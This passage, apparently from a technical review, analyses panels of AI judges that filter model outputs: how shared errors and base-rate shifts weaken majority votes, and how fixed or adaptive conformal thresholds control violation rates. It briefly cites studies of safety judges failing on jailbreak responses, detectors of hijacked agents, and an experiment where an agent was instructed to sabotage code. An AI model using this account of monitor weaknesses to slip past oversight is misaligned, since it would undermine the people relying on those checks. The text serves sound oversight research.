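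The CARE experiments used between 11 and 20 small models as judges. The better of CARE's two versions beat majority voting on all six classification and preference datasets, by between 3 and 21 points. The better version varied by dataset, and on one dataset the other version scored 54.3%, below majority voting's 62.6%. Kohli argues that CARE faces the same limit as other methods because judges from the same family are only slightly more correlated than judges from different families. This is not a strong objection, since CARE looks for factors shared by any judges, whatever their family.

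Hossain and colleagues offer a partial reconciliation in which the best method depends on which judges fail together. They tested rules for deciding which majority verdicts to keep. When they created errors concentrated among a vulnerable group of judges, counting only the support from outside that group raised the share of correct verdicts by 2.3 to 4.9 points. A filter that discounted correlated judges lowered it by 3.3 points in the worst case. On eight factuality datasets without artificial errors, neither filter beat plain majority voting overall. The filters don't change any verdicts, so these results don't refute the Ising model or CARE, but they suggest that an operator should compare any such rule with both a majority vote and the best single judge on labelled outputs before using it.

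Evidence from outside the judges is a more dependable remedy where it exists. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Yang Shu replaced one of seven judges' votes on code with the result of running a fifth of the program's tests. Replacing a vote on the majority side whenever the panel split four to three raised accuracy from 82.44% to 85.62%. The partial tests alone reached 87.60%, though they had an advantage because the full test suite defined which programs were correct.

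### Moving the threshold when errors are shared

Fixed and adaptive rules both rely on the information the judges provide. The table shows the running example of 200 bad and 800 good outputs at every vote threshold, for independent judges and for judges with a latent correlation of 0.6.

| Reject at | Independent: bad released | Independent: good rejected | Shared errors: bad released | Shared errors: good rejected |
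|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 flag | under 1 | 328 | 7 | 213 |
| 2 flags | 1 | 65 | 17 | 102 |
| 3 flags | 12 | 7 | 32 | 52 |
| 4 flags | 53 | under 1 | 53 | 24 |
| 5 flags | 134 | under 1 | 90 | 8 |

When judges share errors, no threshold comes close to the result of a majority vote of independent judges. To release as few as 12 bad outputs, the panel would need a threshold between one flag and two, and it would reject between 102 and 213 good outputs.

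Li and Hai show that a larger panel wouldn't remove this trade-off. With the error rates and correlations they measured, an unlimited panel at its best threshold would still have 68% to 94% of a single judge's loss, depending on the task. In their model, every rule that uses only the votes has an error floor above zero. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that the error can vanish under other assumptions, if judges agree with each other much more on one type of output than on the other. Li and Hai's averages for good and bad items are nearly equal, which gives little reason to expect such a difference in general, although individual pairs of judges may show one.

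An adaptive rule that moves the vote threshold only chooses a different row of the table. It may bring the violation rate to its target, but it will also stop the good outputs counted in that row. Moving the score cut-off may do better, because scores can contain information that votes don't. But if all five judges give a subtle bad output the same low scores as a typical good one, any cut-off low enough to stop the bad output will also stop typical good ones.

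## What a base-rate shift does to a fixed rule

A panel with a fixed vote threshold stays on the same row of that table whatever the base rate π, so its catch rate C and false-alarm rate F don't change. Its violation rate, π(1 − C), grows in proportion to the base rate, so it quadruples if the share of bad outputs quadruples.

For the five independent judges, the shift from 20% to 80% takes a majority vote from a violation rate of 1.2% to 4.6%. Contamination goes from 1.4% to 18.9%, about 13 times as high, because the panel also has far fewer good outputs to release. Out of 1,000 outputs, it releases 12 bad and 793 good before the shift, and 46 bad and 198 good after it. The ratio between the two is

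bad releases / good releases = [π / (1 − π)] × [(1 − C) / (1 − F)]

The prior odds π/(1 − π) rise from 1/4 to 4, so this ratio becomes 16 times as large at every vote threshold.

| Reject at | Violation rate, 20% bad | Violation rate, 80% bad | Contamination, 20% bad | Contamination, 80% bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 flag | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| 2 flags | 0.13% | 0.54% | 0.18% | 2.8% |
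| 3 flags | 1.2% | 4.6% | 1.4% | 18.9% |
| 4 flags | 5.3% | 21.0% | 6.2% | 51.3% |
| 5 flags | 13.4% | 53.8% | 14.4% | 72.9% |

An operator who tunes the rule to the 5% target while 20% of outputs are bad would choose a threshold of four flags, which releases bad outputs at a rate of 5.3%. After the shift, that rate rises to 21%, and more than half of what users receive is bad. The majority rule looked stricter than necessary before the shift but stays just under the target afterwards.

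A fixed rule's violation rate can't exceed its miss rate, because the two are equal when every output is bad. This maximum is 0.7% for two flags, 5.8% for a majority and 26% for four flags. An operator who expects the base rate to change but can't track it can still choose a threshold in advance, since a rule meets a target α as long as the base rate is below α divided by the miss rate. For a 5% target, that limit is 86% for a majority and 19% for four flags. With these judges, the stricter majority rule rejects few additional good outputs. At a base rate of 20%, it rejects 7 per 1,000, while the four-flag rule rejects less than one.

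Guarding against a higher base rate means rejecting more good outputs when the judges share errors. With a latent correlation of 0.6, the rise in the base rate increases the majority's violation rate from 3.2% to 12.8% and its contamination from about 4% to about 41%. Only the one-flag rule would keep the violation rate under 5% at the high base rate, and it rejects more than a quarter of the good outputs.

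When the base rate falls, fewer bad outputs get through, but a larger share of the rejections are mistakes. About 96% of the outputs that the majority rejects are bad at a base rate of 20%, but only 53% are at a base rate of 1%. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) gives an example from AI-generated image detection. If 1% of images were synthetic, 57% of one detector's alerts would be correct, compared with 13% for an ensemble whose false-alarm rate is 9.4 times as high. The ensemble looks better in the paper's main comparison, so a panel that performs best on a test set may be the wrong choice for the outputs it will filter.

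Developers who know the two error rates can do this calculation before deployment, without new data. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) does so for detectors of AI agents that an attacker has taken over. It measures each detector's error rates once, on the full test set, and ranks the detectors by the precision those rates imply at base rates of 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%.

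### What a number of flags means after the shift

The shift also changes the probability that an output with a given number of flags is bad. For the five independent judges, Bayes' rule gives these values:

| Flags | Probability bad, base rate 20% | Probability bad, base rate 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 7.2% |
| 2 | 15% | 74% |
| 3 | 86% | 99% |
| 4 | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
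| 5 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The largest change is among outputs that get exactly two flags. Before the shift, about 69 of every 1,000 outputs fall in this group, and 10 of those are bad. After the shift, about 56 do, and 41 of those are bad. A majority vote releases the whole group in both cases.

An operator who knows the new base rate can correct the probabilities without measuring the judges again:

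new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

Two flags meant odds of 0.176 before the shift. Multiplying by 16 gives 2.81, or 74%. The correction works because the votes are as informative as before and only the starting odds have changed. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) derives this correction for medical classifiers and warns that any error in the original log-odds carries over unchanged. Suppose the operator assumes the judges are independent, but they have a latent correlation of 0.6. The true probability after two flags is then about 23% before the shift and 83% after it, compared with the operator's 15% and 74%. The operator's odds are too low by a factor of 1.7 in both cases. The correction also requires the new base rate, which an operator without checked outcomes has to estimate.

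Without the correction, the old probabilities are too low by an average of 6 percentage points across all outputs after the shift. Outputs with two or three flags account for about nine tenths of that error. For the other flag counts, the probabilities were already close to 0% or 100%, so even a 16-fold change in the odds barely moves them.

The effect of a base-rate shift can be smaller than the errors a model starts with. Iqbal and colleagues resampled five labelled test sets to change their class mixes without changing the texts. They fixed each model's confidence cut-off at the level that had accepted 80% of the development examples, then tracked the error rate among accepted answers. The two main models were Jev, a commercial system that returns probabilities over a list of options and that its vendor describes as calibrated, and a DeBERTa classifier trained on each task. Over 50 moderate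 shifts, Jev deteriorated significantly more than DeBERTa only on financial sentiment, where its calibration error grew by 1.7 points more and its error rate among accepted answers by 2.5 points more. Averaged over 2,000 shifts, the gap was at most one point on any dataset.

These figures compare two models, so they don't show how much either one declined. But before any shift, Jev's calibration error was 9.5 points on financial sentiment and 27.9 points on hate speech. On the hate-speech data, it gave 45.5% of examples a confidence of at least 90%, and only 67.4% of those answers were right. Adjusting such scores for a new base rate would not remove that overconfidence.

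*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) treats a judge's calibration as specific to a particular distribution of cases. It tests whether probability corrections fitted in one domain still work in another, using eight judges and eight domains. A standard method that reweights the old data to resemble the new worked on shifts the researchers constructed but failed between natural domains. They attribute the failure to how the method represented the text. Bayes' rule is similarly dependable when only the base rate has changed, but natural shifts may change other things too.

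### How far the best threshold moves

The threshold may also need to change. In the earlier rejection formula, only the prior odds and the relative cost of a bad release come from outside the votes. Li and Hai call their product κ. The panel should reject whenever κ × L(s) is above 1, where L(s) is the probability that a bad output gets exactly s flags divided by the probability that a good one does. For the five independent judges, L is 0.02 for one flag, 0.70 for two, 25 for three and 910 for four. Economists worked on such rules long before language models. *The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, 1997) derives the optimal rule in a general framework that covers several earlier results.

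If both kinds of error count equally, κ is 0.25 before the shift. Two flags give 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.18, which is below 1, and three give 6.3, so the panel should reject at three. After the shift, κ is 4. One flag now gives 0.08 and two give 2.8, so the best threshold is two. Lowering the threshold from three to two cuts the panel's total error after the shift from 4.8% to 2.2%. For every 1,000 outputs, the panel rejects 41 more bad ones and 15 more good ones.

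The best threshold moves by only one vote because each vote is strong evidence. Changing one judge's vote from a pass to a flag multiplies the odds that the output is bad by 36 (8 for adding the flag and 4.5 for removing the pass). The shift multiplies those odds by 16, which on a log scale is worth about three quarters of a vote. Whether that changes the best whole-number threshold depends on where the exact threshold, before rounding, stood before the shift. If both kinds of error do equal harm, a majority of these judges is the best threshold at any base rate between about 4% and 59%. If a bad release does ten times as much harm as a wrong rejection, two flags is best both before and after the shift, so a rule fixed at two flags does as well as an adaptive one.

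When judges share errors, each additional flag is weaker evidence, so the same shift in the base rate moves the best threshold by more votes. Under the shared-factor model with a latent correlation of 0.6 and equal costs, the best threshold at a base rate of 20% is four flags, with about 77 errors per 1,000 outputs against 84 for a majority. At 80% it is one flag, with about 82 errors against 141. The independence formula gives thresholds of three and two, which shift in the right direction but too little. A fixed rule therefore adds more errors when judges are correlated than the simple example suggests.

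A weighted vote needs the same adjustment, which changes the prior-odds term in its formula but leaves the weights the same. That term is −1.39 when 20% of outputs are bad and +1.39 when 80% are.

Score cut-offs also move with the prior odds, and here intuition can point the wrong way. *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?* (2026) analyses scores that follow two bell curves of equal width σ, centred at μ for one class and −μ for the other. If the class centred at μ is the bad one, the cut-off with the fewest errors is

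t = (σ² / 2μ) × ln[(1 − π) / π]

With μ = σ = 1, raising the share of bad outputs from 20% to 80% lowers the best cut-off from 0.69 to −0.69 but raises the average score from −0.6 to 0.6. An operator who saw scores rise and moved the cut-off to the new average would therefore make the filter more lenient just as bad outputs became common. That cut-off would misclassify 29% of outputs, compared with 16% for a cut-off left at zero and 11% for the best one.

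If the base rate keeps changing, the best fixed threshold is the one that is best for the average base rate, because the expected loss is linear in the base rate. Suppose the stream spends half its time at 20% and half at 80%, and both kinds of error count equally. The independent judges' majority rule then makes 33 errors per 1,000 outputs, and the two-flag rule makes 44. An operator who always knew the base rate and switched between the two rules would make 20. Moving the vote threshold could therefore prevent at most 13 errors per 1,000 outputs compared with a fixed majority here, before counting any mistakes made while detecting each change.

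### What choosing the threshold is worth on real votes

In Li and Hai's held-out test on real panels, choosing the threshold with the independence formula cut the average loss from 60.25 under majority voting to 52.50. Choosing it with a fitted model of the correlations between judges cut the loss to 50.77, which is 15.7% lower than under majority voting (95% interval 13.4% to 16.8%).

About four fifths of the improvement came from choosing a threshold at all, and one fifth from modelling the shared errors. The gain from modelling shared errors is small but probably real, since its interval runs from 0.68 to 2.33 units. The two methods chose different thresholds in 41% of cases, so many of those differences must have had little effect on performance. An operator with limited labels should probably measure each judge's two error rates before the correlations.

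The average covers panels with very different gains. The full method improved on majority voting by 19.9% for panels that included different models, but by only 2.0% for panels made of repeated samples from one model. When the judges nearly always vote the same way, every threshold gives almost the same decisions.

Li and Hai varied κ from 1/4 to 4, which with equal costs corresponds to base rates from 20% to 80%. The best thresholds became stricter as κ rose, as the theory predicts. They changed κ by reweighting the two error rates on a fixed set of items and did not run the panels on a live stream. For a pure base-rate shift, this reweighting gives the same expected loss as a real change in the mix, but it leaves out the operator's problem of noticing the change. Their method was given κ each time and chose a threshold to fit it, whereas a fixed rule uses one threshold for every κ and an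 adaptive rule has to estimate the new value from its data.

Some of the gain is also unrelated to a shift. Judges that are much better at judging one kind of output than the other can need a threshold other than a majority even when κ is 1, and a fixed rule with that threshold can keep this part of the gain permanently.

### What a fixed rule has in its favor

Once someone has set the threshold, a fixed rule needs no feedback. Nobody has to check released outputs, estimate the base rate or decide how quickly to react. Each decision depends only on the votes for that output, so a run of unusual results or late labels can't distort the rule.

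When the base rate returns to 20%, the expected violation rate of the fixed majority rule returns to 1.2% from the next output, because the rule's decisions don't depend on earlier outputs. Suppose the panel examines 1,000 outputs at a base rate of 20%, then 1,000 at 80% and another 1,000 at 20%. The majority rule releases about 12, 46 and 12 bad outputs in the three periods, or 2.3% of all 3,000 outputs. The four-flag rule releases about 53, 210 and 53, or 10.5%.

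The majority rule still meets the 5% target during the shift, though users would notice the change because almost one in five released outputs is bad while it lasts. The four-flag rule misses the target by a wide margin. The results differ only because the operator left more room when choosing the majority threshold, and leaving that room had little downside only because these judges are accurate and err independently.

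### When the judges change as well

All of this assumes that the judges treat good and bad outputs as they did before. If each judge sees one output at a time, a change in the mix should not affect its judgments, and experiments mostly confirm this. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, had three open models classify online comments one by one. In the original dataset, 11% of the comments were toxic. In a balanced version, made by removing harmless comments, 50% were. Llama 3 caught 98.4% of the toxic comments in the original and 98.0% in the balanced version, and the results imply a false-alarm rate of about 30% in both. The share of its flags that were correct rose from 28% to 76%.

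The catch rates matched less closely on hate speech, where another model, Qwen 2.5, went from 70.5% to 78.8%. Removing harmless sentences shouldn't change how many harmful ones a model catches, so something else in the set-up probably caused the difference.

The results changed when the models received many sentences in one prompt and were asked to list the harmful ones. As the harmful share of the prompt rose from 5% to 50%, the models caught a larger fraction of the harmful sentences, but at the highest shares they also became worse at recognising harmless ones. Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that the models have an implicit expectation of how common harmful content is. The increase in flagging is consistent with Bayes' rule, but catch rates stayed below those for sentences judged alone. An operator who wants the judges' rates to stay fixed should therefore give them one output at a time.

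Even then, evidence from medicine gives a reason for caution. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* describes a review of 23 meta-analyses of diagnostic tests. In about one in three of them, accuracy varied with how common the disease was. In pooled analysis, specificity (one minus the false-alarm rate) fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each point that prevalence rose. A 60-point rise in prevalence would then lower specificity by 6 to 30 points, although the relationship may well not hold over such a range. A disease can be more common in one clinic because its patients differ in other ways. Similarly, a stream of AI outputs can get worse for reasons that also make them harder to judge.

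*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) shows how badly judges can fail when the outputs themselves change. It compares the verdicts of four specialised safety judges with 6,642 human labels, collected for responses that four open models gave to adversarial prompts. The study varied the kind of attack, the model under attack and the subject of the request. The main comparison used equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses from every combination of attack and model. This kept the base rate constant, so the poor results came from the judges' own error rates.

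Average accuracy was below 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Moving the cut-off didn't help. The researchers measured how often a judge scored a harmful response higher than a harmless one, which doesn't depend on the cut-off or the base rate. For one judge on one model's responses, this ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, where chance is 0.5.

Combining judges didn't help either. The average of several judges' scores had no clear correlation with human ratings, and on some kinds of request the judges agreed almost unanimously but were wrong. When all the other judges misclassified a response, the remaining judge usually did too, and in one case it classified 17% of such responses correctly.

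The study probably overstates how bad these judges would be on an ordinary stream of outputs. The researchers labelled only responses that another automatic judge had already scored as harmful, which removed the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The remaining cases were difficult, and many were harmless responses that a similar system had misjudged. The four judges also date from 2024. But a panel guarding against determined attackers will meet many difficult cases, and error rates measured on ordinary outputs are a poor guide to its accuracy on them.

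A drop in the judges' accuracy is a different problem for a panel from a base-rate shift. Suppose each of the five judges came to flag 60% of bad outputs and 50% of good ones, which would score 0.55 on the study's measure, and their errors stayed independent. At a base rate of 80%, a majority vote would have a violation rate of 25% and reject half of the good outputs. To get the violation rate below 5%, the panel would have to reject any output that at least one judge flagged, and it would then reject 97% of the good outputs.

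## Moving the threshold from observed results

An adaptive rule changes the panel's threshold as results come in. After the panel releases an output, a person or a test determines whether it was bad, and the rule then makes the panel stricter or more lenient. Of the two rules below, the refit rule reviews the whole record before every decision, while the step rule keeps one number and adjusts it slightly after each result.

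Either rule can move the score cut-off or the vote threshold. Let λ be the strictness, from 0 (release everything) to 1 (reject everything). If judges return scores between 0 and 1, the score cut-off can be 1 − λ, so that lower scores also count as flags as λ rises.

### The refit rule

For each new output, the refit rule has four steps:

1. Take the record of past outputs, with every judge's score and a label for whether each output was bad.
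2. For every possible strictness, replay the record and count the bad outputs the panel would have released.
3. Pick the most lenient strictness at which that count, as a share of all past outputs, stays within the target.
4. Release or reject the new output at that strictness, and add its label to the record when it arrives.

Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, describe a version that guarantees the next output is a bad release with probability at most α. The replayed violation rate on n past outputs must be at most α − (1 − α)/n, where the subtraction allows for the possibility that the next output is a bad release. The guarantee assumes that the outputs are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information, and that a stricter setting never releases a bad output that a more lenient one would have stopped. With a 5% target, the panel can't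 release anything until it has 19 labelled outputs, because the permitted rate is negative before that.

The adaptive majority vote in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* is also a refit rule. It keeps a running rate at the target, and that rate could come from a replay or from the panel's actual releases. In a replay, an old mistake stops counting once the new cut-off would have caught it, but if the rate comes from actual releases, the panel has to make up for old mistakes by staying below the target later.

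### The step rule

The step rule comes from conformal inference, a family of methods for controlling how often a model's predictions are wrong. The model gives a set of possible answers instead of one, and past cases determine how large the sets must be to contain the truth, say, 90% of the time. Standard versions assume exchangeability, meaning that the order of the cases carries no information. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) removes the need for this assumption by enlarging the sets after each miss and shrinking them slightly after each success. Lekeufack and colleagues applied the same update directly to decisions, so it can be used for a panel.

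Let vₜ be 1 if output t is a bad release and 0 otherwise. After each output, the rule sets

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(vₜ − α)

where η is the step size. With η = 0.005 and a 5% target, a bad release raises λ by 0.00475. Any other result, including a wrong rejection, lowers it by 0.00025. One bad release therefore offsets 19 other results, and λ stays level on average only if one output in 20 is a bad release. The rule needs no record of past scores and no estimate of the base rate or the judges' error rates.

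Gibbs and Candès write the update as αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ), where γ is the step size and errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. Their αₜ is an error level, so a lower value is stricter. Setting λₜ = 1 − αₜ and η = γ gives the rule above.

### The long-run guarantee

The proof adds up the updates. Over T outputs, the intermediate values of λ cancel, which leaves

λ_T₊₁ − λ₁ = η × (number of bad releases − αT)

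Dividing by ηT gives

realised violation rate − α = (λ_T₊₁ − λ₁) / (ηT)

This holds for any sequence of outputs, even one that an adversary chose. The rest of the proof bounds λ from above. Once λ reaches 1, the panel rejects everything, so there are no bad releases and λ falls. A single step is smaller than η, so λ never exceeds 1 + η. The realised rate is therefore above the target by at most (1 + η − λ₁)/(ηT), which shrinks towards zero as T grows.

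Prediction sets also have a limit in the lenient direction, because an empty set always misses. Gibbs and Candès combine the two limits into one bound:

|realised error rate − α| ≤ (max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ) / (Tγ)

The guarantee is weak over short periods. The experiments used γ = 0.005. With α₁ = 0.1 and T = 1,000, the bound is 0.905/5, or about 18 percentage points, so a 10% target would allow an error rate of 28%. The bound falls to 1.8 points after 10,000 outputs and 0.18 after 100,000.

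The 18-point limit is the larger of two, and here it applies to error rates below the target. A start at α₁ = 0.1 is near the strict end of the scale, so the error rate can exceed its target by at most 2.1 points. For a panel that starts halfway, at λ₁ = 0.5, that limit is 10.1 points. It could release 151 bad outputs among its first 1,000, against a target of 50, and still meet the guarantee. A strict start is therefore safer for an operator who worries about early mistakes.

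A worst case in *Calibrating Conservatism* shows that no analysis could improve the bound by more than a constant factor. In this case, the rule starts at λ = 0, every output is bad, and the panel releases all of them until λ reaches 1. With η = 0.005 and a 5% target, the panel releases 211 bad outputs in a row. Gibbs and Candès analyse a milder case, in which the right setting never moves and the error rate changes one for one with the setting. If the rule starts 0.1 away from the right setting, the average error rate over the first 1,000 cases is only 2 percentage points from the target.

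Their adaptive rule also did much better than the bound requires. They predicted the volatility of 12 stocks with a 10% error target and examined error rates over two-year windows. For the four stocks they show, the adaptive rule's error rates stayed within the range that chance alone would produce, while the fixed rule's rates went far outside it. They chose those four because the fixed rule clearly failed on them, but the adaptive rule performed well on all 12.

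A panel has no matching guarantee that its violation rate won't be too low. If only 3% of outputs are bad, even releasing everything gives a violation rate of 3%, and λ keeps falling below zero. *Calibrating Conservatism* stops its control variable at zero in one experiment. Such a floor preserves the upper bound because it can only make the panel stricter than the plain update would. A ceiling on λ can break the bound because it may block part of the increase that should follow a bad release. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) state the guarantee only for updates without such limits. They cap how cautious their own robot safety filter can become, but their bound for it allows extra errors and holds only with a chosen probability.

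### A setting that is always safe

The proof relied on λ = 1 producing no bad releases. Lekeufack and colleagues use a weaker condition, which they call "eventually safe". There must be a strictness λ_safe such that, if the system stays at least that strict for K decisions in a row, its average loss over those decisions is no higher than the target, whatever inputs arrive. With strictness pointing upwards as it does here, their bound is

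realised rate ≤ α + [(λ_safe − λ₁)/η + K] / T

K allows for systems that need time to become safe, such as a robot that can't change course in a single step. A panel that can always reject meets the condition with λ_safe = 1 and K = 1, because it can't release a bad output if it releases nothing.

Rejecting every output that gets at least one flag may be too lenient, because the panel still releases bad outputs that no judge flags. Jain and colleagues' 14 judges all missed the same roughly 26% of invalid feedback, so with those judges a one-flag rule would exceed a 5% target once more than about 19% of the feedback was invalid. An operator who moves the vote threshold therefore needs one more setting, k = 0, which rejects everything.

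Rejecting an action must also be harmless. If an agent is halfway through moving a database, blocking its next action may do damage that the violation rate doesn't count. *Calibrating Conservatism* assumes that a fallback action with no loss is always available, and acknowledges as a limitation that one may be hard to find in some domains.

### Step size in stable conditions

Even when conditions are stable, λ keeps moving around the right setting, and a larger step size γ makes it move further. Gibbs and Candès prove that, if the right setting doesn't change, the mean squared gap between the current error probability and the target is at most Lγ/2, where L is the fastest rate at which the error probability changes with the setting. With L = 1 and γ = 0.005, the typical gap is at most 5 percentage points.

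The actual gap is usually smaller. If the violation probability changes one for one with λ, its standard deviation is about √(ηα(1 − α)/2). For a 5% target and η = 0.005, this is 1.1 percentage points, so the probability mostly stays between 3% and 7%. With a step size ten times as large, the standard deviation is 3.4 points.

These swings cancel in the long-run average. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (Gibbs and Candès, 2023) discusses other researchers' criticism that the rule may reach its target by alternating between settings that are too strict and too lenient, without ever finding the right one. The guarantee doesn't rule this out. With η = 1, a panel would reject nearly everything after a single bad release, then grow steadily more lenient over the next 19 outputs, and its violation rate would still average 5%.

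A step size can also be too small. In a simulation by Lekeufack and colleagues, a robot crossed a busy area and a step rule set how strongly it avoided people. With too small a step size, the robot hardly learned to avoid people and hit them. The step size that minimises the theoretical bound is √(2d), where d is the average change in the right setting from one output to the next. For example, a d of 0.0000125 gives a step size of 0.005. Nobody knows d in advance, so the 2023 method runs several step sizes in parallel and favours those that have recently done well.

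The refit rule becomes more precise as its record grows. Its violation probability has a standard deviation of roughly √(α(1 − α)/n), which is 0.7 percentage points after 1,000 labelled outputs and 0.2 after 10,000. In the one-for-one case, a step rule with η = 0.005 is about as precise as a refit on 400 outputs, however long it runs. The refit rule is the better choice if conditions are stable and labels are available, but it adapts slowly when conditions change because it gives old results as much weight as new ones.

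If a panel had a violation probability of exactly 5% on every output, the number of bad outputs it released per 1,000 would still vary by chance, usually between 36 and 64. The step rule reduces this variation because a run of bad releases makes the panel stricter. In the one-for-one case, starting from the right setting, the realised rate over 1,000 outputs has a standard deviation of 0.2 points, compared with 0.7 for a fixed setting.

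An operator might want the running count of bad releases never to exceed 5% of the outputs so far. The panel would then have to reject each of the first 19 outputs, since one bad release among them would break the limit. Liu (2026), in *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction*, proves that limits of this kind require larger prediction sets even when the score distribution is known exactly. The total extra size grows with the logarithm of T if only the final total matters, but with √T if the worst moment in hindsight counts. For a panel, the equivalent of larger sets would be extra rejections.

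### The coarseness of whole votes

Another difficulty with moving the vote threshold is that, at a base rate of 20%, no whole number of votes gives a violation rate of exactly 5%. The five independent judges have violation rates of 1.2% at k = 3, 5.3% at k = 4 and 13.4% at k = 5.

A refit rule that can only choose whole-number thresholds would eventually settle on k = 3, which gives a rate far below the target. This can take a long time, because the 5.3% rate at k = 4 is close to the 5% target. After 1,000 outputs, k = 4 would still look acceptable by chance in about a third of runs.

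The panel could close the gap by rejecting every output with four or more flags and a random 6% of those with exactly three. Liu similarly rounds at random between neighbouring ranks of past scores to get an exact error probability. A step rule can achieve the same mix over time if it keeps a fractional threshold and rounds it to a whole number for each decision. Its long-run average must be 5%, so if it uses only k = 3 and k = 4, it has to use k = 4 for 94% of outputs.

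Hitting the target exactly would be a mistake with these judges because, for every 1,000 outputs, the mix that gives exactly 5% releases 38 more bad outputs than a panel fixed at k = 3 and rejects only six fewer good ones. An operator who treats 5% as a maximum can stop the rule from becoming more lenient than k = 3. Like the floor at zero, this limit preserves the upper bound.

Moving the score cut-off avoids most of this coarseness if scores are fine-grained, but many scores are not. The code reviewers in *Calibrating Conservatism* gave scores from 1 to 10, so a cut-off has only about ten useful positions.

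### Which results someone has to check

The step rule depends only on whether each output was a bad release. Rejected outputs count as zero, so only the released outputs have to be checked. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) makes a similar point about an earlier conformal algorithm, which needs feedback only on whether the prediction set contained the truth.

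At k = 4 and a base rate of 20%, the panel releases about 852 of every 1,000 outputs, and someone still has to check all of them to find the 53 bad ones. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) offers a method that needs fewer checks, in which the system observes each result with a known probability p. It divides the update by p when it observes the result and makes no update otherwise. With p = 10%, people would check about 85 released outputs per 1,000. The average movement of λ stays the same, but each update is ten times as large, so in the one-for-one case the standard deviation of the violation probability rises from 1.1 points to 3.4.

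Staff should check a random sample of outputs, or at least one in which each output's chance of being checked is known. If they check only outputs that users complained about, the rule will control the violation rate among those outputs rather than among all outputs. *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging* (2026) simulates a related problem, in which the system observes the result only for the action it takes. Over 20,000 rounds, an ordinary step rule kept the error rate on logged results almost exactly at its target. But as the simulated shift grew, the error rate that an action would have had across all rounds moved further from the target. Dividing each error by its probability of being logged removed most of the gap.

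The refit rule needs labels for rejected outputs too. A stricter threshold would have released a subset of what the panel released, so labels for released outputs are enough to evaluate it. A more lenient one would also have released some outputs that the panel rejected, whose labels are unknown. If the operator treats these as good, lenient thresholds look safer than they are, but if they are treated as bad, the panel may never become more lenient. Lekeufack and colleagues point out that this need to evaluate decisions the system didn't take restricts where the method applies. The problem didn't arise in the coding experiment in *Calibrating Conservatism*, because the researchers had told the agent when to sabotage its code and so knew every label.

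Neither rule accounts for wrong rejections. To measure them, someone has to audit a random sample of rejected outputs, and wrong rejections are hard to find when the panel is good. At k = 3, the panel rejects about 195 of every 1,000 outputs, and only seven of those are good, so an audit of one rejection in ten would find, on average, fewer than one wrong rejection per 1,000 outputs.

### Late results and wrong results

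Results often arrive late. If each one arrives within D outputs, the step rule can update λ whenever a result comes in. *Calibrating Conservatism* proves that the upper bound then becomes

realised rate ≤ α + [(λ_safe − λ₁)/η + D + 1] / T

A delay of 100 outputs adds 10 percentage points to the bound after 1,000 outputs but 0.1 after 100,000. The delay adds the same amount to the two-sided bound for prediction sets in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (Wang and Simeone, 2026).

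El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, analyse a different design, in which the result for output t updates the setting used for that output, and the new setting applies to output t + τ. This amounts to τ separate step rules used in rotation, each updated from only a fraction of the results. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) recommends the same arrangement for an algorithm that requests labels and receives them late. The guarantee is much weaker because the bound is about τ times as large. With ten rules, the earlier figure of 18 points becomes 181, which is too large to guarantee anything. A single λ with a delay of ten outputs adds just one point, so it looks like the safer design for a panel.

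Some results never arrive, for instance because human reviewers can keep only a few cases open at once. Wang and Simeone choose at random which cases to follow and weight the results to make up for the missing ones. They prove that this method can converge at the same rate as a system that follows every case, and that the number of open cases needs to grow only with log(T / longest delay), where T is the number of outputs. For 100,000 outputs and a maximum delay of 100, that logarithm is about seven, though the theory leaves out constant factors.

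*Calibrating Conservatism* shows that if the errors in the feedback average zero regardless of what has happened before, they add at most σ√(2 ln(1/δ)/T) to the bound on the violation rate with probability 1 − δ, where σ measures the size of the errors. With σ = 0.1, T = 1,000 and 95% probability, this is 0.8 percentage points. If the errors don't average zero, they can permanently shift the violation rate by as much as σ.

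Mistakes in yes-or-no labels rarely average zero, because most released outputs are good and there are more chances to call a good output bad than the reverse. Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback*, prove a bound with a term for this imbalance:

|false reports of an error − missed errors| / T

Another term accounts for the threshold drift that wrong updates cause. When feedback was flipped at random in an image-classification task, the prediction sets became too large and contained the right answer more often than the 90% target.

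The same would happen to a panel. Suppose the checker mislabels 2% of released outputs, good and bad alike. At a base rate of 20%, the step rule would hold the reported violation rate at 5%, but the true rate would be about 3.5%. If the checker instead raised no false alarms but missed a fifth of the bad releases, the true rate would be 6.25%.

The effect is severe if the checker is another judge. Suppose a sixth judge, as good as the other five, checked the released outputs and wrongly flagged 10% of the good ones. False alarms alone would keep the reported rate above 5% whenever the panel released much more than half of all outputs. The step rule would then make the panel reject at least half of the outputs, although only a fifth are bad.

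### What a violation rate on target leaves out

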